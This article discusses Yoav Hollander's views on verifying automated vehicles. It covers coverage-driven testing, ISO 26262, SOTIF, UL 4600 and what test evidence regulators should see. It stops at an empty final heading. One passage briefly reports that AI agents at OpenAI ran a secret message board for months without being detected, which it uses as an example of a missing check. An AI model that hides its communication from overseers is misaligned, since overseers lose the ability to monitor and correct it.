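# Yoav Hollander on autonomous vehicle safety standards and regulation

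## Hollander's work and the standards he comments on

Yoav Hollander is a verification engineer and the founder and chief technology officer of Foretellix, a company that makes tools for testing automated vehicles. He uses "verification" to mean finding out whether a system behaves safely and as intended, mainly by looking for bugs. He spent the first part of his career verifying computer chips. Since 2015 he has written about verifying self-driving cars, and so also about the safety standards that carmakers follow and the test evidence that regulators ask for.

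Three standards matter most. ISO 26262 covers electronics and software that malfunction. ISO 21448, which engineers usually call SOTIF (for "safety of the intended functionality"), covers systems that work as built but are still dangerous. UL 4600 covers the overall argument that a vehicle with no human driver is safe enough.

### From chips to cars

Hollander worked first at National Semiconductor's design centre in Israel, where he built a general verification environment for processors, and then at Digital Equipment Corporation's Israeli design centre. In 1992, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Yoav Hollander*, he developed a programming language for testing chips, with help from Amos Noy, Yaron Kashai and Guy Mosenson. He called it "e", short for "English minus minus", a joke on C++. A tool named Specman read programs in e and generated test inputs automatically. In 1995 he founded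 a company, later renamed Verisity, to sell the tool. Verisity went public in 2001, and Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, bought it for $315 million in 2005, according to Foretellix's *Our team*.

The e language became IEEE 1647, the first of three verification standards whose creation Hollander led, according to his author's note in Hollander (2025). The second is the Portable Test and Stimulus Standard (PSS) from the chip-industry body Accellera, which lets engineers write a chip test once and reuse it on different platforms. The third is ASAM OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language for describing driving situations; ASAM is a standards body for automotive testing and measurement. In Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), he also says that he "co-originated" coverage-driven verification, which became standard practice for chips and which he now wants carmakers to use.

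His move to cars began in 2015, when he attended a symposium on autonomous vehicle testing in Stuttgart and sent his notes to colleagues. Their replies encouraged him to start a blog that July, as Hollander (2015) recounts in its first post. In the notes, *My impressions from the Stuttgart Autonomous Vehicles Test & Development symposium*, he warns that these are the first impressions of "a complete outsider". He was struck that most testing put a human in a car or in a driving simulator, while automatic tests on real hardware made up a small share and tests in software alone a very small one. This was roughly the reverse of how chip companies tested.

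Foretellix sells the kind of testing Hollander recommends. By May 2019 the first customers were starting to use its tool, Foretify, as he told Illya Verpraet in *AVT Expo Interview* (2019). The company also leads the development of OpenSCENARIO DSL within ASAM and sells an implementation of it, according to Foretellix's *ASAM OpenSCENARIO® DSL*. Foretellix's guide to the field, *Making Sense of the Standards in AV*, describes the company as "an influential member" of the team behind UN R185, a recent United Nations regulation on automated driving. Hollander argues that regulators should look at coverage data, and a rule to that effect would bring his company business. He is open about this, and warns at the start of his main post on regulation, *Bridging AV verification and AV regulation*, that it mentions Foretellix more than usual. His interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is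 a good reason to check his claims against independent sources.

### Coverage-driven verification, step by step

One speaker in Stuttgart, from the automotive software firm ETAS, said that driving involves more combinations of variables than there are atoms in the universe, so nobody can test them all. Hollander found this naive. Chip engineers face the same problem even when they test a circuit that adds two integers. For 32-bit numbers there are about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years. Engineers instead decide which kinds of sum matter, such as those that overflow or those that include a zero, and then check that their random tests have reached every kind.

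Coverage-driven verification turns that habit into a loop, which Hollander set out for cars in the December 2018 post on regulation. Take a cut-in, the example he gave Verpraet: a car in the next lane moves into the space ahead of the automated vehicle, which has to slow down or otherwise make room. (The numbers that follow are only illustrations.)

The loop starts with a verification plan, which lists the risks to be tested and the scenarios and coverage goals for each. A scenario is a described driving situation, and coverage measures which planned situations and combinations the tests have reached. In *Spec bugs*, a slide deck from October 2025, Hollander (2025) lists the kinds of variation such a plan should include: the behaviour of other road users, the shape of the road, weather, national traffic rules, faults such as a puncture or a failed camera, and a passenger's request for an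 emergency stop. For the cut-in, a team might choose four bands of distance between the cars, three bands of closing speed, cuts from the left and from the right, and dry, wet and snowy roads. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations, and the team might want at least 50 runs of each.

Next, an engineer writes the cut-in as an abstract scenario, leaving those values open. A car starts in the adjacent lane and enters the automated vehicle's lane some distance ahead, at some lower speed. The scenario also includes limits so that the tool doesn't waste runs on impossible cases, such as two cars in the same spot.

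The tool generates many concrete scenarios from this one description, picking each one's values at random within the limits. In one, the other car might enter from the right on a wet road, 12 metres ahead and 6 metres per second slower. If neither car changes speed, they collide in two seconds. The tool can also combine scenarios, so that the same cut-in happens while a tyre is low or a camera is slightly misaligned.

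Hollander's rule was that "your testing should reflect expected usage, as well as your fears". Some speakers in Stuttgart wanted the random tests to follow the real distribution of traffic, which he thought was a beginner's mistake. A test set with that distribution would contain hardly any close cut-ins in snow.

The team then runs the concrete scenarios, most of them in simulation and some on a test track, and records two things about each run. One is whether the vehicle behaved well. An automatic checker flags collisions, and it should also flag warning signs such as a very short time to collision. In the 2018 post, Hollander calls grading behaviour "a really tough topic" and puts off discussing it.

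The other record is of what happened in the run, which may differ from the tool's target. The vehicle under test drives itself, so nobody can script its behaviour. Suppose the target is a 12-metre gap, but the vehicle detects a car in the next lane drifting over and brakes early, making the gap 25 metres. The run then counts towards the wider band, and the 12-metre case remains untested.

The team then combines the coverage from all the runs. After 10,000 runs, the 72 combinations have had about 139 runs each on average, but some may have had none. For example, there may have been no close cut-ins in snow, because the vehicle always slows down early on snow. An engineer can make the other car swerve later and more sharply to force the case, or conclude that it can't happen and remove it from the goals.

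The loop then repeats with a better plan. If a failure reveals an area the engineers had never considered, they add a scenario for it. If bugs cluster at junctions, they give junctions more weight. A company that expands to Japan adds driving on the left to its plan. In his slides, Hollander says that verification "is never complete" and aims instead for the largest reduction in risk per week that a given number of people and computers can achieve.

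A coverage figure therefore depends on the plan behind it. A team could cover all 72 combinations and still not know what its vehicle does when the car cutting in is towing a trailer, because trailers were not in the plan. Hollander proposes mixing many kinds of variation at random and continuing to extend the plan as surprises turn up. This makes the team more likely to test a case like the trailer, but it doesn't show how many such cases the plan still misses.

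### The three standards

ISO 26262 is the oldest of the three. The first edition, ISO (2011), applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. The second, ISO (2018), applies to all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. It covers hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related electrical and electronic systems, including their software. In the cut-in, that could be a brake controller that fails just as the other car moves over. The 2018 edition is still current, but ISO is developing a third. The comment period on a working draft of its first part closed in March 2026, according to ISO's project record.

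SOTIF covers the same cut-in when nothing breaks. The radar and the software work as designed, but the radar picks up a motorcycle too late in heavy rain, or the designers never thought about motorcycles that squeeze in between lanes. The standard calls both "functional insufficiencies", the first of performance and the second of specification. It leaves faults to ISO 26262 and excludes cyberattacks.

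ISO published SOTIF in two steps. The first, in January 2019, was a 54-page "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue before it has agreed a full standard. ISO (2019) dealt mainly with emergency braking and with driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2 (on the usual scale of 0 to 5), where a human is still in charge. The full standard, ISO (2022), followed in June 2022. It has 181 pages and covers levels 1 to 5, where level 5 is a car that can drive itself anywhere. It replaced the 2019 text and is the current edition, though ISO began drafting the next one in July 2026.

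The American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories published the first edition of UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. The standard covers autonomous products that operate without human supervision, according to Underwriters Laboratories (2020). It requires the developer to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case for a robotaxi might include the claim that the vehicle copes with cut-ins on the roads it will use, and might offer the coverage results as part of the evidence. A second edition, published on 15 March 2022, revised the requirements for safety cases and sensors, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*. The third and current edition, from March 2023, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous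 Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

### Who decides, and when

A carmaker is not legally required to follow any of these documents unless an authority makes them mandatory. Legal requirements vary by country, but two systems dominate.

Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. European countries and Japan work this way, largely through United Nations regulations under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's approvals. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the rules, and the authority can act afterwards, for instance by investigating a defect and ordering a recall. The United States is the main example. The difference matters a good deal for test evidence, because an approval authority can ask for the results of cut-in tests before the first car is sold, while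 an authority under self-certification may first ask for them after a crash.

In his 2018 post on regulation, Hollander wrote that the United States has historically leaned towards letting the industry regulate itself, whereas European regulators have tended to tell companies "exactly how you should do it". He added that China, Japan and other countries made it hard to generalise about what regulators want, and he set national differences aside for the rest of the post.

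His contrast partly matches the legal one, but it is about how much detail regulators prescribe, whereas the legal difference is about who decides and when. These two differences don't always go together. American manufacturers certify their own cars, but against federal standards that are sometimes extremely detailed, even specifying the crash-test dummy. A European authority can have the power to refuse approval and still let the manufacturer choose the test methods. His remark, made eight years ago, is best read as an engineer's quick impression of two regulatory cultures.

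### Where he has set out his views

Hollander gives his views on the standards in blog posts and talks, and has published no formal critique. Some of these sources are more reliable than others. The most informal are his reports on trips to an event in Stuttgart. The first dates from 2015, when he was new to the field, and he returned in later years. A report from June 2018 is mostly about practical obstacles, such as getting a simulation to run the same way twice.

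Hollander's post of December 2018 is the most useful source on regulation. It grew out of a workshop on the OpenSCENARIO language that November, and he discusses what regulators should see and why a safety case should come first. The post appeared a month before the first SOTIF document was published and sixteen months before UL 4600, so it can't be a judgement on the text of either.

Hollander's October 2025 slides come after the current editions of all three standards, but their subject is what he calls spec bugs, cases in which the stated requirements fail to capture what people want. He wrote them for people who work on AI safety, and since June 2025 he has proposed similar methods for verifying advanced AI. Only one line in the slides is about the standards, and it contrasts ISO 26262's language of requirements with SOTIF's language of the "unsafe unknown".

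## Which failures ISO 26262 and SOTIF address

Hollander's one-line contrast between ISO 26262 and SOTIF is based on a classification of failures he developed between 2015 and 2017. He sorts failures by cause, because two cars can hit a cyclist in the same way for reasons that need different tests.

### Four kinds of failure

A random hardware fault has a physical cause and can occur even when no engineer has made a mistake. For example, a cosmic ray can hit a memory chip and change a stored 0 to a 1, so the processor uses the wrong number. Chip makers know roughly how often this happens.

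In Foretellix's *What's new in AV verification* (2017), his report from that year's Stuttgart symposium, Hollander describes an automated vehicle that brakes too late for a cyclist because its vision, its brakes, or both are inadequate. He calls this an expected bug because the engineers knew that cameras have limits. He admits that the name is slightly off, since nobody expected those limits to cause a collision in these particular conditions. The remedy is something like a better camera.

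In one of Hollander's examples of an unexpected bug, the car brakes too late only when a cyclist appears in the first few seconds after a switch from manual driving. The camera and the brakes are fine, but a software error affects those few seconds. In another, a cyclist appears while the car is receiving an urgent message from another vehicle.

A spec bug is an unexpected bug in which the stated requirements are wrong or don't cover the situation, so a system can meet all of them and still do harm. Hollander's usual example is a stationary delivery robot that blocked a wheelchair user at a crossing. He writes in his 2025 slides that "probably nobody thought" a robot doing nothing could be unsafe.

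The incident is less clear than that. It happened at the University of Pittsburgh in 2019. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student, wrote that the robots waited in the curb ramp she needed to reach the sidewalk, and that one had "trapped" her, according to The Pitt News' *Starship issues new statement after reviewing footage of viral incident*. The manufacturer, Starship Technologies, first apologised, blamed a mapping problem and said that its robots are meant to stop behind the ramp. Pittsburgh City Paper reported that the company withdrew the apology a day later, saying its video showed her passing the robot without stopping. Ackerman stood by her account because she had had to change her path. If the robots did have a rule about stopping behind the ramp, then somebody had thought of the problem and the fault was in the map, not the requirement, so it wasn't a spec bug by Hollander's definition.

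Foretellix's *It’s the spec bugs that kill you* (2015) retells a story from the software engineer Michael Jackson. An American soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates for an air strike into a GPS device, noticed that the battery was low, replaced it and pressed "Fire". The device had reset the coordinates to its own position when it restarted, so the strike killed him and three comrades. Hollander had no inside knowledge of the device, but he thinks the programmer probably implemented the specification correctly and tested the code against it.

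In a comment on the 2017 post, a reader named Yaccov objected that the line between expected and unexpected bugs is fuzzy, since any unexpected bug becomes an expected one once somebody finds it. Yaccov argued that the industry should therefore log all bugs and accidents in a common database and update its tests. Hollander replied that he meant categories of bug. Machine vision will never be perfect, he said, so engineers can suspect vision failures in any new design. He conceded that software bugs also fall into classes, such as bugs that follow a reset, but said each bug still comes as a surprise.

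His reply mostly works. A database entry for the cyclist bug would help stop that bug from returning, but the next error after a switch from manual driving might involve a lorry and a dirty sensor. However, Hollander himself points to a catalogue of around 1,500 possible vision problems that regulators could turn into tests. Broad classes can help with software too. "Mode changes", one of the generic hazard patterns he took from Jackson in 2015, fits the switch from manual driving well. An engineer who knew the pattern would test the seconds after every switch, even without knowing what might go wrong.

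### Fault trees and software

Hollander's main remark about ISO 26262 is in *About faults and bugs*, a July 2016 Foretellix post that is mostly about fault tree analysis. Engineers use this method to calculate how often a system will fail from how often its parts fail. They put the disaster at the top, such as an aircraft falling out of the sky, and break it down into causes joined by "and" or "or". Then they give each of the lowest causes a known probability and calculate upwards.

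His example is the electronic throttle in the Toyota unintended-acceleration case, which he knew from a talk by Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. A main processor controls the throttle with about 250,000 lines of code, and a second processor monitors it. Slightly simplified, his tree is:

- main processor fails *and* monitor fails → throttle out of control
- throttle out of control *or* pedal stuck in the floor mat → unintended acceleration
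- unintended acceleration *and* some further condition → accident

As an invented example, suppose each processor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour, and the two fail independently. The probability that both fail in the same hour is 10<sup>−5</sup> × 10<sup>−5</sup> = 10<sup>−10</sup>. If the floor mat makes the pedal stick with a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour, the total probability of unintended acceleration is about 1.01 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour, nearly all of it from the floor mat.

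If a software bug can also disable both processors at once, with a probability of 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, the true total is about eleven times what the tree gave. The engineers can't tell, because they don't know the bug exists. Hollander's main objection is that a fault tree works only for problems people already understand, and "we don't understand bugs until we have captured them". He writes that the idea of eliminating unanticipated bugs at a whiteboard sounds like "a cruel joke" to someone who has spent a career building tools to find them.

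He also doubts that a failure probability for software means much. The bug that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on its maiden flight was there "with a probability of 1". Engineers could add a bug to the fault tree after finding it, but it makes more sense to fix the bug, which leaves the tree unchanged.

He still keeps much of the method. Fault trees suit mechanical parts and also components that are right only most of the time, such as machine-learning systems. In Foretellix's *Checking probabilistic components* (2016), he imagines cars that drift out of their lanes ten times as often on hilly roads with the sun ahead. On those roads, an accident that requires two neighbouring cars to drift towards each other is 10 × 10 = 100 times as likely.

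He also keeps the "failure containment region", a boundary that stops one failure from spreading. The throttle monitor needs its own processor for this reason. Toyota's design shared some components between the two, according to Hollander, which creates a single point of failure. (He notes elsewhere that investigators found bad practices but no specific bug that was sure to have caused the problem.)

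Hollander proposes connecting fault trees to coverage-driven testing. The event "main processor fails" would have four possible causes: a flipped bit, a hardware design bug, a software bug, or a test command that makes the processor fail for no reason. Only the flipped bit has a known probability. The test command lets a team see how the rest of the car copes with a failure whose cause nobody has found yet. Hollander presents this as a direction for research and leaves open how to connect the two methods in practice.

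### What ISO 26262 requires for software

In the same 2016 post, Hollander says that most people who apply ISO 26262 seem to simulate cosmic-ray-style faults and don't try to estimate bugs in software or hardware logic. He asks readers to correct him if they know anyone who calculates a software failure rate and feeds it back into the fault tree.

This would be wrong as a description of the standard itself, because ISO 26262 also covers systematic faults, which come from mistakes made during development. They include design bugs, errors introduced by software tools and faults in the requirements document, according to DeepChip (2017), a website for chip designers. The late braking after a switch from manual driving is a systematic fault, so a carmaker that follows the standard can't ignore it.

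But Hollander was describing estimates made in practice. ISO 26262 sets failure-rate targets for random hardware failures, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *FuSa Flow For Achieving An ASIL-C Safety Architecture*. It sets no such targets for software, but requires more careful development where a failure would be more dangerous.

The level of care depends on three ratings: how severe the harm could be (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (C0 to C3). None of them measures how likely the software is to fail. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that turns these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. If all three ratings are at least 1, their sum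 determines the level. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A failure to brake for cyclists in a city, with nobody at the wheel, would plausibly score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10.

Hollander's remark is therefore fair as a comment on where the standard applies its numerical targets. Siemens' *Getting ISO 26262 faults straight*, a blog post by a chip engineer who welcomed the standard, likewise calls it "obsessed" with random hardware faults. Neither post includes a survey of carmakers, so Hollander's claim about "most people" is an impression.

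### Requirements and unknown situations

ISO 26262 defines a malfunction as a failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to the design intent", as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) quotes it. Behaviour that matches the design intent but is still dangerous falls under SOTIF. The two standards therefore divide the four kinds of failure roughly as follows.

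| Failure | Standard that covers it |
|---|---|
| A cosmic ray flips a memory bit | ISO 26262, as a random hardware fault |
| The car brakes late because its vision is weak | SOTIF, as an insufficiency of performance |
| The car brakes late only just after a switch from manual driving | ISO 26262, as a systematic fault |
| The designers never considered the situation | SOTIF, as an insufficiency of specification |

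In Foretellix's *Estimating the residual risk of ADAS / AV* (2021), Hollander writes that unexpected bugs "mostly correspond" to the unknown unsafe conditions in SOTIF. This fits spec bugs but not ordinary software errors, because ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) leaves faults to ISO 26262. The difference may not matter much to a test team, since the same random mix of scenarios can reveal either kind of bug. It matters more to whoever has to document the failure under the right standard.

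Hollander's contrast between requirements and the "unsafe unknown", in his October 2025 slides, is about method and is part of a criticism of requirements-based design in general. He argues that the first list of requirements is always incomplete unless it includes "never do anything bad". So a team finds a bug, adds a requirement that it shouldn't happen, and waits for the next one. A team that starts from SOTIF's question has a reason to look for situations that aren't on the list.

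The contrast is slightly oversimplified, because SOTIF also deals with what engineers already know. The contents list of ISO (2022) includes a full clause on evaluating known scenarios. But the gap he describes does exist. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip company Qualcomm, analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Under ISO 26262, they rated its unintended activation as needing only ordinary quality management, because the driver remains responsible. In their SOTIF analysis of the same feature, they found a hazard that needed more work. The perception software could misclassify an unsuitable road as suitable and prompt drivers to let go when they needed to steer.

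Hollander has long made a stronger claim, that spec bugs are the ones that kill people and projects. He bases this on experience and individual cases, and gives no count. A study he cites in the 2021 post covered about 500 bugs in two open-source driving systems, and by his account most were logic errors, crashes and the like. This doesn't refute him, because the systems were at an early stage and the study counted bugs rather than deaths. But it means ordinary software errors deserve plenty of attention too.

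### Driving systems that start with almost no specification

An end-to-end driving system is a neural network, or something close to one, that learns to turn sensor data directly into driving. Hollander thinks such systems make incomplete requirements a bigger problem. Hollander writes in the slides that a team building one often starts with almost no specification. The team trains the system to copy good human drivers and then improves it by trial and error, so the initial specification is in effect to drive like a good human, only more safely. Writing requirements also seems less urgent because the system has hardly any separate components that have to fit together. The team adds scenarios and automatic checks as it goes, and these gradually become the specification.

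The lack of components also makes testing harder. In a conventional design, engineers can test the part that detects cyclists separately from the part that decides when to brake. With an end-to-end system, they mostly have to test the whole car as a black box, and it may not behave the same way twice. Developers add outputs that people can read, such as a list of the objects the system has detected, but Hollander calls these "suspect", presumably because the system may not base its driving on them.

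Hollander may be underrating imitation. Human drivers follow many conventions that engineers would not think to write down, such as leaving a gap for someone who is struggling to cross. A network trained on their driving could learn some of these and so avoid certain spec bugs. It could just as easily learn bad habits, and only testing would reveal which ones. Hollander offers no data comparing the two kinds of system. He is more convincing when he argues that fewer written requirements leave testers with less to check the car's behaviour against.

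Most current designs aren't purely end-to-end. Hollander's slides show a typical automated vehicle with learned software for most of the driving, plus a monitor and a backup system that follow hand-written rules. Engineers can still write requirements for the monitor and backup system in the usual way.

### The exchange with Hardi Hungar

If nobody can list the unexpected bugs, a regulator might reasonably leave them to the manufacturer. Hollander encountered this view at the 2017 Stuttgart symposium, where Hardi Hungar of the German Aerospace Center spoke about testing automated highway driving. Hungar proposed simulating a cut-in many times, with distances and speeds drawn from the distribution expected in real traffic. Hollander wanted tests to favour rare cases, so he asked Hungar why he would use that distribution.

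In his 2017 Foretellix post, Hollander paraphrases Hungar as answering that he had been talking about regulators' needs. Regulators want to examine expected bugs so that they can put each bug's severity and probability into ISO 26262's risk formulas. They assume that manufacturers will deal with the unexpected ones. Hungar commented on a draft of the post, so the paraphrase is probably fair.

His reason makes sense. Suppose that in real traffic 1 cut-in in 1,000 leaves a gap of less than ten metres, and the car crashes in 1 of every 100 such cases. The risk is then 1 crash per 100,000 cut-ins, and a regulator can weigh that figure against how bad the crashes are. If half of the cut-ins in the tests were that close, the raw crash rate would be 1 in 200, because the tests would include far more close cut-ins than real traffic does.

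Hollander replies with a comparison to chip makers, who also take full responsibility for unexpected bugs. Standards bodies sometimes supply compliance tests for expected bugs, but passing them usually takes much less work than the company's own search for bugs. The companies search hard because they know a single bug can ruin a product or cost a fortune, as with the FDIV bug, a division error in Intel's Pentium processor.

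Carmakers also risk damaged reputations and expensive lawsuits. But it is much less clear what counts as enough testing for a car. Some safety standards require a process and a safety case. Hollander considers these good but hard to measure or compare between companies, especially when software changes quickly. He also thinks unexpected bugs will attract the worst publicity, because the public will ask how the company could have failed to think of them.

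He concludes that manufacturers would welcome a standard way to show how well they had looked for unexpected bugs, even an imperfect one. He thinks they would accept a regulator's scenario-based test if it covered both kinds and they could adapt it. He was guessing at what other companies wanted, and Foretellix was building a tool for such testing at the time. The incentive argument is still good, because a manufacturer that can't show how thoroughly it searched gets little credit for searching harder than its competitors. Regulators would still have reason to keep Hungar's tests, because those are the ones that produce a risk figure.

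### Why rare-case tests give no failure rate

Hollander concedes that his preferred tests can't directly show how often a bug would occur on the road. Suppose a team makes sharp turns ten times as common in simulation as on the road, and finds a bug. In his 2016 Foretellix post on probabilistic components, he calls it "hopelessly naïve" to divide the bug's frequency by ten, because the effects mostly don't scale that way. For example, if 1 turn in 100 is sharp on the road and 1 in 10 is sharp in the tests, a bug that needs three sharp turns in a row has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of occurring on the road and a 1 in 1,000 chance in testing. Dividing by ten makes the bug look a hundred times as common as it is.

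A statistical method called importance sampling can correct for this. It weights each run by how likely its conditions are on the road compared with in the tests, which here means dividing by 1,000. But the team has to know every condition that matters and how often those conditions occur together. Hollander reports in Foretellix's *ADS residual risk* (2021) that Mark Koren, a Stanford doctoral student who had co-written a survey of such methods, confirmed this limit to him. For a software bug that nobody has found yet, the team doesn't know which conditions matter.

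The alternative is to drive, or simulate, ordinary traffic until failures appear. Human drivers in the United States cause about 7 deaths per billion kilometres, according to Hollander's 2021 post on estimating risk. Under a simple model with a constant death rate, a fleet would need to drive about 3 ÷ (7 × 10<sup>−9</sup>), or 430 million, kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers. It might then have to start again after a software update. Foretellix's *Don’t stay in Monte Carlo (for AV verification)* (2019) adds that most of this driving would cover ordinary situations, where a mature system has few bugs left.

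In 2016 Hollander suggested a manual workaround for the problem. The team tests for rare cases until it is finding new bugs only slowly. For each bug found in the last two weeks, it then works out how often the conditions that trigger the bug arise in real life. It adds up these frequencies and multiplies the total by "some healthy factor". The result is a rough estimate of how often the software would fail if the team stopped testing at that point.

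If the last two weeks produced three bugs, whose conditions arise once in 10 million, once in 20 million and once in 50 million kilometres, together they would cause 0.17 failures per million kilometres. Applying a safety factor of three gives an estimate of about one failure every 2 million kilometres. The estimate uses the recent bugs, which the team will presumably fix, as a proxy for the ones it hasn't found.

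Hollander rated the idea of estimating software failure rates only "Maybe". He knew of no practical tool for it and of nobody in the automated-vehicle industry who was doing it. The procedure takes a lot of manual work, and he doesn't explain how to choose the safety factor. The estimate also falls whenever the team finds fewer bugs, whatever the reason. In his 2026 post for Foretellix, he acknowledges that when bug discovery levels off, either the remaining risk is acceptable or the testing has become "stuck". A team that keeps running the same kinds of test could therefore conclude that a car is safe when the tests are just missing its remaining bugs.

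By February 2021 he was more confident in the procedure. He had added the severity of each bug to it, and he now said that it gave a "reasonable estimate" and was the best available, though he still saw no way to automate it. He looked at one candidate method that comes from ecology. Ecologists use the species they have seen in a forest to estimate how many they have missed, and security researchers use the same mathematics to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain in a program. But the number of undiscovered bugs doesn't show how often each would occur on the road or how much harm it would do. Marcel Böhme, who developed the method, agreed that it would need extending to account for severity and for engineers who change the tests during testing.

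Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, still list the remaining risk and the question of when to stop testing among the fundamental problems of scenario-based testing.

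## The test evidence Hollander wants regulators to see

In December 2018, on the Foretellix blog, Hollander asked how many scenario runs a company should have to show a regulator. He had heard views ranging from 50 to 100 tightly scripted track tests, in the style of the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP, to a company's entire verification effort. He reduced them to two answers:

- Run about 100 specific scenarios on a test track and 10,000 specific scenarios in simulation.
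- Do the same, but also show the regulator the coverage from the billion or so runs the company did for its own verification. Let the regulator audit the verification plan, the coverage reports and even individual runs picked at random.

Hollander prefers the second answer. The numbers are only illustrative, since he tells readers not to take those in the first answer too seriously and introduces the billion with "say". He counts scenario runs, and one simulation can contain several.

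The proposal goes back to Foretellix's *How to write AV scenarios (and some notes about Pegasus)*, which Hollander wrote in January 2018. Pegasus was a German project to develop a procedure for testing and approving automated driving. *Test Specifications for Highly Automated Driving Functions* (Hungar, Köster and Mazzega, 2017), which came out of the project, proposed a catalogue of scenarios with adjustable parameters as the test specification. Hollander had not attended the Pegasus symposium but had read its slides. He liked the approach but thought it looked mainly for expected bugs, the kinds engineers already know about.

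He suggested that manufacturers and authorities share a verification framework that could in principle find every kind of bug. Manufacturers would use it for their full search for bugs. Authorities would run or assess part of that work, and they or an independent body would at least review the rest. By December he was calling this "one holistic framework for both verification and regulation", though he admitted it would be hard to achieve. For instance, engineers want to record what happens inside the vehicle's software, such as when it first detected another car, but regulators will normally want to ignore that.

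### What a billion runs can find

As an illustration, suppose a vehicle fails only when five things coincide: a cut-in, a wet road, low sun, a soft tyre and a slightly misaligned camera. If the test generator puts each of them into a tenth of its runs, independently, all five coincide in 1 of 100,000 runs. (They would coincide far less often on the road, because Hollander's random tests deliberately favour rare conditions.)

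The chance that 10,000 random runs include the combination at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 10%. A billion runs would include it about 10,000 times. But the 10,000 simulated tests in the first answer are a fixed list, not a random sample, so they include the combination only if somebody put it there, and rerunning them won't add it.

Even a billion runs have only a 10% chance of including a combination that comes up once in 10 billion runs. A run that includes it helps only if a check detects the failure. If the car drifts towards the kerb and no check measures its distance from the kerb, the team will miss the bug even if it occurs in 10,000 runs.

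Hollander stresses this problem in Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (2026), a post about AI models. AI agents at OpenAI had run a secret message board for months, and he writes that "the checker that would have found it did not exist". He also says that mature verification teams spend much of their effort estimating how much behaviour no check covers.

The number of runs is also a crude measure of how well a company has searched for failures. Foretellix's *Misc. stuff* (2019) describes a DeepMind paper about an AI agent that failed a simulated humanoid task about once in 110,000 attempts. Ten thousand random attempts would have had about a 9% chance of revealing any failure. The researchers trained a second system on the failures of earlier, less capable versions of the agent, and it found failures much faster than random testing. A company with a good search method might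 therefore learn more from a million runs than a competitor does from a billion.

### Four premises

Hollander doesn't lay out his argument formally, but it depends on four premises:

1. Small test sets miss rare combinations.
2. Companies can tune their vehicles to tests they know about.
3. The large body of runs already exists, because companies need it for their own verification.
4. An auditor can judge that work without repeating it.

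The arithmetic supports the claim about rare combinations, but small test sets can have a different purpose. In *Independent validation will help AVs meet higher safety standards*, Colford proposed that regulators start by independently testing the 100 most common scenarios, such as merging onto a freeway. He argued that a highly automated car that can't manage those shouldn't be on public roads. Such a test sets a minimum standard, and nobody has to take the company's word for the result. Hollander can accept this because his preferred answer keeps the small test set, though he denies that it is enough.

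Hollander mentions tuning to the tests in half a sentence. A regulator could prevent much of it without seeing a billion runs, by keeping the tests secret or choosing the distances and speeds at random on the day of the test. Hollander doesn't consider either option in the December post.

Companies can also tune to coverage targets. Foretellix's *AV coverage and performance metrics* (2019) explains that whoever defines coverage decides what to record, how to divide it into bands, which bands to combine and how much weight each gets. The cut-in plan described earlier had 72 combinations, including four bands of distance. A team that merged those four bands into one would have 18 combinations and could report complete coverage without testing a single close cut-in. An auditor would need to read the plan, not just the percentage, to notice.

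The premise that the runs already exist was plausible for the largest developers. Hollander wrote in 2018 that Waymo had about 20,000 simulations running at any given time. If each lasted a minute, Waymo would complete a billion in 35 days. The premise was less plausible for the rest of the industry. At the 2017 Stuttgart symposium, Hollander had asked several simulator vendors how they would randomise roads and scenarios on a massive scale. He reported on the Foretellix blog that the most common reaction was "Why would you want to do that?" Under his proposal, companies that thought this way would have had to start doing the runs.

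The runs may also be out of date. In June 2018 Hollander estimated that a company needs "perhaps many millions" of scenario runs for each software release. At that rate, a total of a billion would include many runs of older versions. He warns that retraining a vehicle's machine-learning software can change its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. A regulator should therefore ask how many of the runs used the version that will go on sale.

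In his 2025 slides, Hollander says that a vehicle maker that buys driving software can't just trust the supplier's tests and has to test again with its own sensors and in its own operating conditions. This is a good argument against judging the work without repeating it. Ideally, he says, the supplier would hand over its whole test environment along with the software, so that the buyer could run and extend it. The same solution would suit a regulator. In comments on the forum LessWrong about testing AI systems, he argues that spot-audits are cheap because every run leaves a log and an auditor can easily request simulations of new scenarios.

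A spot-audit is more likely to find a common problem than a rare one. Suppose a company has wrongly recorded 1% of its runs. An auditor who reviews 300 random runs has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But if the company's checks missed a failure in 1 of every 100,000 runs, the same audit has a 0.3% chance of finding it.

An auditor looking for rare failures should ask for particular runs, such as the closest cut-ins in snow. Hollander describes this kind of search in Foretellix (2018), a post he wrote after an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. A user could ask the system for every run of a given situation or for the ones with the worst grades, or ask it to run many more like them in the next day's tests. He wanted the public to be able to check whether a company had tested the situation behind a particular accident.

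### What an auditor would still have to trust

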